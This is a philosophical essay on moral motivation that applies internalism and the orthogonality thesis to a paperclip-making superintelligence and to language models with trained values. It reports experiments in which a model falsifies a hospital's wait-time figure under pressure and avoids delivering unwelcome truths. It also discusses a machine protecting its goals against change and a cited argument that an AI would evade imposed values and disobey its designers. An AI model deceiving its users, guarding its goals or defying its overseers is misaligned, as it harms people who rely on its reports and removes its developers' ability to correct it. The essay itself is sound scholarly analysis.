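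The figure for the healthy Anna is the most important, because it counts against both versions of judgment internalism. The psychopath case alone cannot test the weaker version, because people who say yes may think psychopaths are not rational or normal, and those who say no may think psychopaths cannot make any moral judgments. Strandberg and Björklund favour the second explanation for the low figure, which came mainly from participants who had not studied philosophy.

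Björnsson and colleagues, including Strandberg and Björklund, then wrote a story in which Anna could do good without giving anything up. She is choosing between two identical phones at the same price, and $20 will go to starving children if she takes the left one. She classes not taking it as "morally wrong" but has not "even the slightest impulse or desire" to take it. The researchers varied the explanation for her indifference and asked each participant whether Anna *understands*, *believes* or *herself thinks* that not choosing the left phone is wrong. In a comparison case, she feels torn but chooses a phone in the colour she prefers. The table gives the percentage of each group, of 33 to 88 people, who said yes. The researchers asked the "herself thinks" question in only two of the cases.

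| Anna's situation | Understands | Believes | Herself thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is unmoved because she lacks empathy, like a psychopath | 76% | 46% | 49% |
| She is unmoved, and calls acts "wrong" only because others do | 51% | 45% | 20% |
| She is unmoved, with no explanation | 55% | 36% | – |
| She is unmoved because a personal crisis has left her listless | 81% | 70% | – |
| She is moved, but another wish wins | 85% | 80% | – |

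When the question about Anna, the psychopath, used "believes" instead of "understands", the share of respondents who said yes fell from a large majority to slightly under half. The researchers tested whether people credit her with understanding in order to blame her. If they do, more people should say that she understands when she shoots a hiker than when she shoots a motorcycle, but 58% said so for the hiker and 62% for the motorcycle. The researchers' best remaining guess is that believing something involves endorsing it in a way that understanding it does not.

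Björnsson and colleagues conclude that most people probably have an internalist conception of moral belief. They discount many of the "believes" answers, because people were just as willing to say that Anna believes the act wrong when she was only following other people's usage. But the "herself thinks" answers suggest that their conclusion is mistaken. Only 20% said that Anna herself thinks the act wrong in the inverted-commas case, so participants could recognise that kind of judgment when the story described it. In the psychopath case 49% said so, and it is difficult to dismiss all of them as having inverted commas in mind.

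The two sets of results may be compatible. People may treat Anna's unexplained indifference as strong evidence, but not proof, that she does not really think the act wrong. They would then tend to say that she does not believe it is wrong, while allowing that someone like her *could*. Motivational externalists can accept this, since they too expect that moral judgments normally motivate people. A claim about what moral words mean is best tested by asking what is possible, so Strandberg and Björklund's question is more relevant. However, the word "could" is ambiguous, and participants may have understood it differently.

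A study that Prinz cites describes two marijuana smokers. One says that smoking it is wrong but feels no guilt and does not mind others doing it. The other says that it is not wrong but feels guilty and disapproves of other smokers. Most participants thought that only the second really considered it wrong. This suggests that people sometimes rely more on someone's feelings than on their words when deciding what that person believes, but it does not show that moral judgments must involve feelings.

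### What philosophers think

Professional philosophers are about evenly divided on moral motivation. Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited to take the 2020 PhilPapers survey completed it. Of the 1,429 whose answers on this question counted, 41.0% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 39.3% externalism. These figures exclude people who skipped the question or said that they did not know the issue well enough.

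They are not comparable with the headline figures from the first survey in 2009, which covered fewer departments and included those people. A like-for-like comparison on the survey's website shows a small reversal:

| | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Internalism | 34.9% | 29.6% |
| Externalism | 29.8% | 33.2% |

Specialists were divided too. Among 102 metaethicists in the first survey, 45 favoured internalism and 37 externalism.

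In 2020, 586 respondents favoured internalism about moral motivation and 339 favoured noncognitivism, so at least 247 internalists must have had some other explanation of why moral judgments motivate. The survey had no question on whether moral judgment moves everyone or only rational people, so some of these internalists may accept Roskies's description of her patients.

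## The superintelligent machine that knows what is right

Psychopaths and brain-injured patients are hard to interpret partly because nobody can be sure how well they understand morality. We can avoid this uncertainty by imagining a machine that understands morality better than anyone. Its builders gave it one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible, and it has become far better than people at every intellectual task, including moral philosophy. It now believes, correctly, that killing people to make paperclips from the iron in their bodies would be wrong. Would this belief stop it?

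### Any intelligence with any goal

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who devised the paperclip example, thinks we cannot count on it. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he defends the *orthogonality thesis*, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any goal, even counting grains of sand.

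In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. A machine whose goal was to be less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any machine that had it. Armstrong therefore claims only that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any other goal. Anyone who denies this about some goal must hold that nobody could build an efficient machine with that goal, even if a whole society spent a million years trying.

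If moral knowledge necessarily changes what an agent wants, nobody could build a machine that knows what is right but wants only to make paperclips. This sounds incredible, but on that assumption it may be no stranger than saying that nobody could build a machine that knows geometry but doesn't know that triangles have three sides.

### From moral knowledge to good conduct

The argument that the machine would hold back goes like this:

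1. There are moral facts, which do not depend on what anyone thinks.
2. A *superintelligence*, a machine far more intelligent than any person, would learn these facts.
3. Anyone who judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it morally ought to do.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) calls the combined premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In his version, moral knowledge must make the machine act well, not just give it some motivation to do so. He doubts that the premises are all true, but grants that if they are, we should expect the machine to give up making paperclips.

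Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reports that 65% of the metaethicists in the 2020 PhilPapers survey favoured moral realism and 41% favoured judgment internalism. But Dung adds that moral realists are more likely than other philosophers to be motivational externalists, so the combination is less popular than these figures might suggest.

### What Goldman, Korsgaard and Smith would say

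Goldman would reject the premise that moral judgments necessarily motivate. He would also question the moral facts, since he denies that there are objective values, but on his view the argument fails even if we grant them. The machine is also not irrational by his standard, because killing people does not defeat any of its own concerns.

Reasons internalism implies that the machine has no moral reason to spare anyone if nothing in its motivational set connects with morality. In Goldman's terms, there is a moral reason not to kill people, but the machine does not have it. In Williams's terms, no sound deliberative route leads from the goal of making paperclips to sparing people for their own sake. The machine may have other reasons to spare them, such as needing them to run its factories, but it will lose that one once robots can do the work.

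This verdict changes if judgment internalism is true. A machine that sincerely judged killing wrong would then have some motivation not to kill, so its motivational set would contain something connected to morality. Even a reasons internalist could then say it had a moral reason.

Korsgaard would have to say that the machine contradicts itself, because treating its own goal as a source of reasons commits it to valuing other rational beings. In 1994 Smith would have called it irrational because its own judgment doesn't move it, and would have expected full rationality to give it the same desires as everyone else. By 2024 he would have said that it falls short as an agent without a desire not to interfere with others. But that argument relies on agents benefiting from not interfering with one another, and a machine too powerful for anyone to interfere with would gain little from that.

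Even if Korsgaard or Smith is right, an irrational machine could still kill everyone. Bostrom deliberately makes his thesis about intelligence, not rationality in any richer sense. Parfit's man who does not care about future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could still be superb at planning. According to a 2015 post on the Oxford University Press blog, Kantian arguments apply only to rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values, and a machine could be extremely good at satisfying its desires without being such an agent.

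*Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012) calls this a dubious game with definitions, because skill at planning may be what makes it impossible to remain indifferent to future Tuesdays. That is plausible for the man with this indifference, since his plans for one day conflict with what he will want on another, but better planning would expose no such conflict in a machine that always wants paperclips.

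### Dung's two replies

Some philosophers think that intelligence and moral thinking depend on each other. Dung discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and to ethical considerations are so closely connected that we could not easily remove one ability from a machine without damaging the other. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if people can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, a machine that surpasses them in every domain can too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, but Armstrong lists several eminent scientists who did evil things, including the physicist Philipp Lenard.

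Dung answers that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and not care what they recommend. It could also reconsider its goal, but would normally have no motive to change it, because a machine that stopped wanting paperclips would make fewer of them. Dung compares the machine to someone who wants their football team to win. Changing that goal would be a bad way to achieve it, since they might end up playing for the other side.

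Häggström gives much the same answer but describes an exception. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The machine's concern for paperclips then gives it a good reason to stop caring about them.

This reply assumes that nothing can motivate the machine unless it serves a goal the machine already has. Nagel would deny this, since he thinks a belief about reasons can produce a new desire without relying on an existing one. Häggström admits that his own version of the reply is somewhat circular for this reason. People also seem to change their final goals after reflection. Dung suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like the human drives for food and oxygen, which people do not revise, or that machines may differ from people. The comparison with oxygen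 does not help much, because people do come to care about strangers or animals for their own sake, even if they have never reconsidered breathing.

Dung's reply to the argument from moral facts is stronger. Judgment internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction that moral thinking will cause good behaviour. Judgment internalists can accept that a machine might tell us that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips without hesitation. They would say that the machine was not making a genuine moral judgment, just as they say that an amoralist uses "wrong" in inverted commas, but Dung remarks that this is "not comforting".

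If Dung is right, the argument uses "moral knowledge" in two senses. A superintelligence would surely learn which acts people call wrong, what each moral theory implies and which arguments are best. But if genuine moral judgments also require motivation, intelligence alone does not guarantee that the machine will make them.

McDowell could resist this, because he thinks that someone who is unmoved has failed to see the situation fully. The machine would then be missing a fact as well as a motive, and it would be odd to call it superior to people at everything. Bostrom could accept that description, since a machine might be unable to comprehend moral facts fully and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

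Dung also finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward that its designers specify. Designers can choose almost any reward, and systems trained to play video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing properly. Dung leaves open whether such a wide range of rewards could also produce systems with much broader abilities. Whether such training gives present systems anything like desires is a separate question.

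### A motive that is too weak, or never arises

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it shows only that the machine has *some* motivation to act well. Other motives can outweigh it, as Huck's love for Jim outweighs his conscience. Bostrom points out that a strong enough standing desire could override whatever motivation a belief supplies. A paperclip-making machine with a faint moral motive might spare people if doing so didn't reduce its output, but people contain iron it could use, so sparing them would mean fewer paperclips.

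*Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* replies that if moral beliefs motivate at all, they probably motivate strongly, because they seem to give people decisive reasons. This confuses how strong a reason is with how strongly it motivates someone. A smoker may believe she has decisive reason to stop and still light another cigarette.

The machine might also avoid forming the judgment. Bostrom argues that almost any agent has an instrumental reason to protect its final goals. If the machine predicted that thinking hard about ethics would weaken its desire for paperclips, it would have a reason not to start, much as someone who loves meat may decline to watch a film about slaughterhouses. It could still study moral beliefs as facts about what people think. But it might form the judgment before it realized that doing so could weaken its desire for paperclips.

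### The case for self-motivating moral truths

Those who think that moral truths motivate anyone who understands them can answer that ignorance of morality would be a serious handicap for a dangerous machine. Human behaviour depends heavily on moral beliefs, so a machine that did not understand morality would predict people badly in unfamiliar situations. A machine that planned to turn people into paperclips would need to predict them very well, because they would fight hard to stop it. In learning to predict them, it would come to understand morality, and on their view this would motivate it to leave people alone.

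If this is right, a machine could still be brilliant at counting sand while understanding nothing about ethics. The argument rules out the machines that worry Bostrom, superintelligences whose goals would harm people. The exceptions are a machine so powerful that human resistance does not matter and one whose plan nobody would notice until it was too late.

It also seems arbitrary to expect a general reasoner to have a blind spot only about morality. A machine able to take over the world would know a great deal of mathematics, which it could not learn just by looking. If careful thought can discover moral truths, we would need to explain why the machine missed them.

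The weak point is the step from predicting people to understanding moral truth. To predict Huck's neighbours, the machine would have to understand that they think helping a runaway slave is wicked. It could understand this without agreeing, like the ethnographer in Queloz's account of Williams, who can understand other people's reasons without sharing them. If understanding the neighbours' morality were enough to motivate the machine, it would be motivated to return Jim to Miss Watson.

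Two papers defend a link between intelligence and values in other ways. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may show that intelligence develops along with some values, but they need not be moral values, since a clever predator has them too. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to, and would be morally obliged to disobey designers who demanded something else. This is more plausible, but "genuine moral agent" already seems to imply that moral considerations can motivate the AI.

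A machine moved by moral truth might not be safe for people either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point that if the moral truth were that we should maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might replace human beings with matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which it would convert almost all of the accessible universe but leave us the Milky Way.

### What people expect of an intelligent machine

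Many people who have never heard of these arguments expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, report nine studies with 3,895 participants. All nine were *preregistered*, which means the researchers recorded their plans in advance. After four pilot studies, they ran five main studies in which people in the UK read about an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom.

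In one study of 695 people, some read that experts had rated the agent's intelligence as extremely high, and others that they had rated it as very low. Those who read the high rating thought the agent more moral. The partial eta squared was 0.116, meaning that the description accounted for about 12% of the variation in participants' answers that other factors in the analysis didn't explain.

People might have meant only that intelligent agents are better at moral reasoning, so the last three studies had separate questions about *moral competence*, such as knowing moral norms and being able to justify an action, and *moral motivation*, such as concern to avoid harm, help others and be fair. They also defined "intelligence" for participants as only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were, which is close to Bostrom's sense.

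| What participants did | Effect of intelligence on moral competence | Effect on moral motivation |
|---|---|---|
| 353 people rated an agent of high or low intelligence | Partial eta squared 0.50 | Partial eta squared 0.16 |
| 362 people rated an agent before and after a breakthrough made it far more intelligent | Up about 2.4 points out of 7 for Tom and 2.5 for OmegaAI | Up about 0.8 points for Tom (*d* = 0.56) and 1.8 for OmegaAI (*d* = 1.07) |
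| 365 people said how much such a breakthrough would change the agent | *d* = 1.25 for both | *d* = 0.89 for Tom and 0.92 for OmegaAI |

Here *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers varied. Researchers usually call a *d* of 0.8 large. The effect on moral motivation was smaller than the effect on competence, but still substantial. People who learned only that OmegaAI had become better at achieving its goals expected it to care more about others.

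In the last study, participants also expected the breakthrough to make OmegaAI more trustworthy (*d* = 0.78), and those who expected a bigger rise in moral motivation tended to expect a bigger rise in trustworthiness. But participants also expected it to become more dangerous (*d* = 0.46). The results for danger varied across studies, so participants do not simply assume that greater intelligence makes a machine safer.

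Myers and Everett worry that people will trust capable machines for the wrong reason. More capable AI systems currently tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to safety training, which companies could cut back. Some participants may have assumed that OmegaAI's developers would train it to behave well, even though the story mentioned only a breakthrough in intelligence. The studies also measured what people expected, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Someone could expect OmegaAI to care more about people and still agree with Dung that intelligence alone would not make it care.

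## The language model with trained values: does anything in it play the part of desire?

The paperclip machine wants paperclips by stipulation, but it is unclear whether real language models want anything. Suppose developers train a model to be honest, and a hospital uses it to file its quarterly figures. The average emergency room wait was 38 minutes, and the state pays the hospital a bonus if the average is below 30. The hospital tells the model that it will get a better score if the bonus arrives, and nobody is likely to check the figure. Does the model have a reason to enter 38 rather than 29? Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested real models on a similar case in *Principled Under Pressure*, with mixed results.

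For a reasons internalist, the answer depends on what, if anything, is in the model's motivational set. The most obvious candidates are its trained dispositions. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to make some responses more likely, and the effects last from one task to the next. Williams counts dispositions to evaluate things as part of the set, so a trained tendency to treat the fact that a figure is false as counting against entering it seems to qualify.

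The goals in the model's instructions are a weaker candidate for the part of desire. Owen Wingrave's family also told him to enlist, but this gave him no motive to do so. An instruction seems to matter to the model only because training has disposed it to follow instructions. If it has that disposition, the hospital's wish for a bonus can matter to it as an employer's wishes matter to a loyal employee.

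The model also presents a character. Daily Nous (2025) quotes one of the people who shaped Anthropic's model Claude as wanting it to have a "rich sense of character", including a sense of when to care and how far to respect people's autonomy. It isn't obvious that a model has any motives apart from those of the characters it presents. It may therefore be wrong to say that the character is honest and the model is only playing it, as an actor with a life offstage might play an honest clerk. *Against Coercion* cites a proposal by Beckmann and Butlin that the best candidate for a subject is a single running conversation, rather than the hardware or the trained network. If that is right, the motivational set might differ between two tasks that the same network is doing at once.

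### Desire, theory by theory

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that, on most leading theories, some existing systems have beliefs and desires. These systems are *language agents*, which add memory files and a planning program to a language model. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, whose inhabitants are language agents. One agent was described in its file as wanting to plan a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

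Many *dispositionalists* hold that a desire is a disposition to act. On this view, the Smallville agent wants a party, because it does what it thinks will bring one about. *Interpretationists*, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that something has a desire if its behaviour makes sense as the rational pursuit of that desire. The agent's many conversations would be hard to explain if it did not have the goal of a party. *Representationalists* require an inner state that stands for what the agent wants and helps to cause its behaviour. The sentence in the agent's file does both, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that the agent's language of thought is English.

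Some theories are less favourable to the view that language agents have beliefs and desires. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that belief involves dispositions to have conscious experiences as well as dispositions to act. If language agents are not conscious, he would count them as borderline believers at most. On the hedonic theory, which ties desire to pleasure, an agent that could not feel pleasure could not have desires.

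The objection about inner organisation comes from *psychofunctionalism*, which identifies desires by the role they play in the best scientific theory of the human mind. A language agent works so differently from a brain that it may have nothing in that role. The usual reply is that this is chauvinistic, because if intelligent aliens visited us, we could probably tell that they wanted things before we knew how their brains worked. This seems a good reply to anyone who insists on human machinery in every detail. It is less effective against someone who thinks a few features of human desire are essential, such as its connection with learning from rewards, and asks whether language agents have them.

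Another worry about the Smallville agent is that it seems to have acquired its desire too easily. A clerk who finds a note on her desk that reads "You want the hospital to get its bonus" does not come to want this just by reading it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the clerk has other desires that let her resist the note, whereas the agent's program plans from its files.

The hospital's model has a written goal, the bonus, and a trained disposition, honesty, which the theories treat differently. Representationalists can easily find the bonus, because it is in the instructions. Honesty is harder to find, because no file contains a sentence about it. *Against Coercion* cites research suggesting that models have internal states that correspond to concepts such as honesty and affect what they write. But a skilled liar also needs the concept of honesty, so finding it in a model would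 not show that the model wants to be honest. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* treats a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act as separate questions. For honesty, the dispositions matter more, and experiments can test them.

### Orderly preferences that do not motivate

If experimenters repeatedly ask a model to choose between pairs of outcomes, they can try to fit a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number so that the model usually chooses the outcome with the higher number. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that such functions fit larger models better. Larger models are also more decisive, and less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

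A hypothetical choice has no consequences for a model, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Here too, more capable models generally had more consistent preferences. All the models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, the effect is equivalent to choosing such a question only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy and think that a helpful and honest model would not do it. That seems too strict, since honest people also prefer to let someone else break bad news. But the result suggests that the hospital's model might look for a way to avoid reporting any figure.

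Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for outcomes it prefers. They first fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models. The functions predicted further choices with 94% accuracy on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, supposedly for a competition. The prompt said that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving 1,000 people from a named country. Each model wrote one version for an outcome it ranked high and another for one it ranked low, and a panel of other models judged which version was better without knowing what was at stake. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompts in other ways:

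| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, rather than low | 51.2% |
| A plea to do well, rather than none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, rather than "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, rather than none | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. A plea to try harder improved the models' work, so they were not already doing their best. They might not have believed in the sponsor, but then it is puzzling that harmful outcomes made their work worse. Perhaps harmful outcomes trigger habits from safety training, whether or not the model believes in them. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted preferences are not desires that motivate models the way similar preferences would motivate an animal. That is a fair conclusion about these writing tasks, but they also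 mention research by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict what they refused to do and which donations they recommended.

A model with orderly preferences and no inclination to work to satisfy them resembles Goldman's depressed tennis player. But her judgment that playing would be good was once part of a complete desire, and nobody has shown that a model's preferences ever were.

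### Stated values and actual choices

Zhou and Ackerman inferred preferences from choices, while other researchers start from what models say they value. Wang and colleagues report that Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) found a substantial gap between models' stated values and the actions they chose in light of those values. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. The models then chose between courses of action in 3,000 situations taken from requests for advice on Reddit, with each option expressing a different value. The correlation between the values they reported and the values their choices expressed was only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for the 47 people whose answers counted. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that models have no values, unless we would also conclude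 that people have none.

Many of these experiments are also weakened by their use of hypothetical choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) contrasts the principles that models state with their decisions in detailed situations, and calls the decisions revealed preferences. Wang and colleagues object that a model deciding whether to divert an imaginary trolley faces no real choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares models' answers with moves they made in games. In the final round, with nothing left to plan for, answers and moves differed most consistently on how much money the model won for itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between moral judgment and behaviour widens sharply when models act autonomously.

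Reblitz-Richardson's hospital scenario is also imaginary, but it asks for a judgment and an action in the same situation. Dana works in the hospital's office, and the director has said that the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. Dana can enter 38 minutes, enter 29 after adjusting some hand-filled records, or ask for an extension. In one conversation, the model reads about Dana and says which option is right. In another, it plays Dana and has to choose. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should enter 38, but as Dana it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the bonus and the threat to Dana's job, the model no longer usually entered 29.

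The full experiment used 248 scenarios. This model acted against its own judgment in about one in five of those that passed the screening, more often than it did without the pressure. The model could reason before it judged but had to act by giving a single letter, so the comparison is not perfectly even. The lack of reasoning probably explains part of the gap, because the model's choices moved back towards its judgment when it reasoned about the stakes before acting. The model also judged what Dana should do, not what it should do itself, and that difference mattered for the brain-injured patients too.

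Models first learn to predict text, and the training after that stage made a big difference. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each developed a model from the same Llama-3.1 network. Meta's model acted against its own judgment under pressure, while Ai2's showed no detectable gap between judgment and action. Motivational externalists would expect something like this, since two models that learned about morality from the same text could differ in the other dispositions needed to act on a judgment. Judgment internalists can point to the 12 runs in which OLMo did not enter 29 and say that its judgment motivated it, but too weakly.

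### Goldman's components, one by one

Goldman treats desire as a cluster of features, so we can check the hospital's model for each one. The table's last row is there because he thinks a desire gives someone a reason only if it fits with broader concerns, though this condition is not part of his definition of desire.

| Feature | What we know about the model's honesty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition to act | Training makes true reports more likely, though in some models pressure can reverse the choice | Present, sometimes weakly |
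| Positive evaluation | The model calls the true entry right and can explain why | Present in what it writes; otherwise unknown |
| Feeling | It has no racing heart or sweating palms, and there is no agreed test for experience | Bodily side absent; experience unknown |
| Connection with broader concerns | Its honesty might depend on a concern for patients, or on nothing else | Unknown |

The evaluation is uncertain because a model trained on human writing would probably call honesty right whether or not it valued honesty. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, cites a finding by Simmons that models adjust their moral justifications to the political identity in the prompt. If the hospital's model would defend false reporting just as fluently when playing a cynical accountant, its defence of honesty is weak evidence that it values honesty.

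Utility functions cannot tell us about the last row, for a reason that de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives in discussing people. Miriam wants a vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. For her, the value of an outcome *o* is

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over the other outcomes *x* that it affects.

Here r(*o*) is what the outcome *o* is worth to her in itself, and Impact(*o*, *x*) is the expected value that *o* adds by changing the chances of *x*. The vaccination may have no value in itself but a high total value. A utility function represents only the total, so it would be the same for someone who liked injections for their own sake.

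In the same way, two models might prefer true reports equally strongly, one because patients rely on them and the other for no further reason. Experimenters could try to tell the models apart by changing what they believe. If a model's preference for entering 38 disappeared when it learned that nobody would ever use the figure, that would be some evidence of concern for the people who normally use such figures.

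### Does a motivational set need feeling?

Williams includes patterns of emotional reaction in the motivational set but doesn't say that everything in it must be felt. A person can be committed to a project for years and seldom feel anything about it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar point about desire when they suggest that someone could act from duty without pleasure. Goldman's depressed player has lost her feelings about tennis but still, in his view, has a reason to buy the racquet. So neither Williams nor Goldman seems able to exclude the model from having reasons merely because it feels nothing.

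Smithies and Weiss can exclude it because they think Quinn's radio man lacks a felt attraction. On their view, a model that felt nothing would have no reason to be honest, however reliable its reports were.

Whether models feel anything depends partly on what pleasure is. If it is a distinctive kind of experience, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see little reason to think that language agents have it. Other philosophers hold that pleasure is representing that one's desires are, on balance, becoming better satisfied. Developers could add something like this to a language agent by having it estimate, after each action, how much the action advanced its goals. It is hard to believe that writing down such an estimate would be a form of enjoyment, but defenders of the theory can reply that this objection assumes their theory is false.

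### Following a rule and deliberating from a value

Two models might both enter 38, one because it expects a penalty for lying and the other because it values honesty. *Against Coercion* argues that this difference is crucial. Engineers can build safety into a lift, but a language model has to interpret its safety instructions and weigh them against other considerations. If those instructions amount to "accept these values or we will change or delete you", the article argues, a capable agent will treat them as external constraints and look for ways around them. But an agent that identifies with a value has its own grounds for acting on it.

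The article illustrates identification with an imaginary "Psychopathy Pill", which would stop people caring about babies. Most of us would refuse it, even if we were offered a reward and knew we would never regret taking the pill. We can imagine giving the hospital's model a similar option to delete its disposition to be honest. If it is honest only to avoid penalties, and the penalties have stopped, it has no motive to keep the disposition. If it values honesty, it has a motive to refuse, because it can foresee the false reports it would file afterwards.

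This test helps show whether an agent values something for its own sake, but not whether that value is moral. The paperclip machine would also refuse a pill that made it indifferent to paperclips.

The article's inference that values imposed in training must remain external is less convincing, because it confuses how a disposition arose with what now sustains it. The original motive can give way to another, as it can in children who learn to share. Low scores for lying might teach a model to avoid low scores, or might leave it disposed to avoid lying. We would have to examine the trained model to know which happened, because penalties in training could produce either.

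Reblitz-Richardson's results offer some evidence on this question. In a separate set of scenarios, a written rule required someone's approval before an action, and waiting for approval would harm a third person. If reasoning helped the models act on a concern for people, we might expect it to move them away from the rule. In OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning moved them towards the rule. In Meta's model, reasoning mostly led to contacting the approver, and the effect was only about a seventh as large as in the main experiment. The first two models look more like rule-followers than agents deliberating from a concern for others. But a conscientious official might also insist on approval because she thinks the rule protects people in the long run.

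An agent can also deliberate from a value without identifying with it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built a household agent whose values are seven numbers, including one each for achievement, pleasure and looking after the home. The agent proposes goals, compares how much each would contribute to the seven values, multiplies each contribution by the number for that value, and plans for the highest total. For example, it may have to decide whether to steady a vase or clean up some waste first. Its values enter its deliberation more openly than most people's do. Yet the researchers can give it a different personality by changing the numbers, and nothing in this design gives it a motive to object. If identification requires such a motive, this agent deliberates from values that are not fully its own.

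### "Values" as a description of behaviour

Many researchers use the word "values" without meaning any of this. Wang and colleagues use "preference" descriptively, for a stable disposition to choose some tasks over others. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, puts "values" in quotation marks and uses it for a system's *objective function*, the measure that training is designed to maximise or minimise. In this sense, the "values" of the hospital's model are whatever its developers scored during training, which may differ from the honesty they hoped for.

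However, the objective function is a poor candidate for a motivational set. It describes how training changed the model, but the trained model need not represent or pursue it. LaCroix himself mentions that a trained system's behaviour can fail to match a well-specified objective. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but people rarely make everyday choices with that aim.

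Some philosophers go further and doubt that models have anything like human attitudes. Currie, in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, denies that ChatGPT has emotions or the kinds of beliefs and desires that people have. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, notes that people ask questions because they want to know something and think the hearer can tell them, and asks whether anything similar explains a model's replies. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that models are cultural technologies, like printing presses, which pass on what people have written. They argue that even new text could inherit its meaning from human writing, but that the idea is harder to defend when a model seems to refer to something new.

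Nobody thinks a printing press wants to be honest when it prints a true figure, but it is less natural to compare a press to a system that reads a hospital's records, considers its options and enters a number that may never have appeared before. Dennett would credit such a system with desires if this explains its behaviour better than treating it as a mere artefact. It is not clear that desires give a better explanation of OLMo's behaviour as Dana. We could say that OLMo wants to be honest but wants to keep its job more, or simply that mentioning a bonus makes certain answers more likely. So far, we can predict about as much with the second description as with the first.

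### Does the model have a reason to enter 38?

If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right about language agents, and the hospital's model wants to be honest, reasons internalism allows that it has a reason to enter 38. It may also have a reason to enter 29, because it wants to follow its instructions. But if its only desires are the ones in its instructions, the bonus gives it a reason to lie, and it has a reason to be honest only if honesty serves some other instruction.

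Goldman would ask for more than a trained disposition. If the model's honesty is isolated, it is like the radio man, and the fact that 29 is false gives it no reason to enter 38. If its honesty belongs to a broad concern for the people who rely on the figures, their need for a true figure gives it a reason to enter 38. A model that is honest only to avoid penalties has a reason to be honest when someone might check. Nobody is likely to check this figure, so that model is in the same position as the knave with the housekeeper's money.

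If "values" only describes how the model behaves, the model has no motivational set, and an internalist should say that it has no reason to enter either number. The developers and the hospital's staff may still have good reasons to make sure it enters 38. In Goldman's terms, there may also *be* a moral reason to enter 38, which the model does not have but the staff do if they are morally minded.

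Externalists such as Scanlon and Parfit do not need to find a desire, because they can say that patients' future reliance on the figure counts in favour of entering 38 whatever the model wants. But they still have to decide which things can have reasons at all, since an oven timer has no reason to ring on time, however much the cook depends on it. Plausibly, an agent must be able to recognise considerations and sometimes act on them. *Against Coercion* argues that current models arguably meet a weak version of this requirement. The evidence for that seems better than the evidence that they have desires. Models can explain why a false figure would mislead people, and in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, reasoning about the stakes changed what some of them did.
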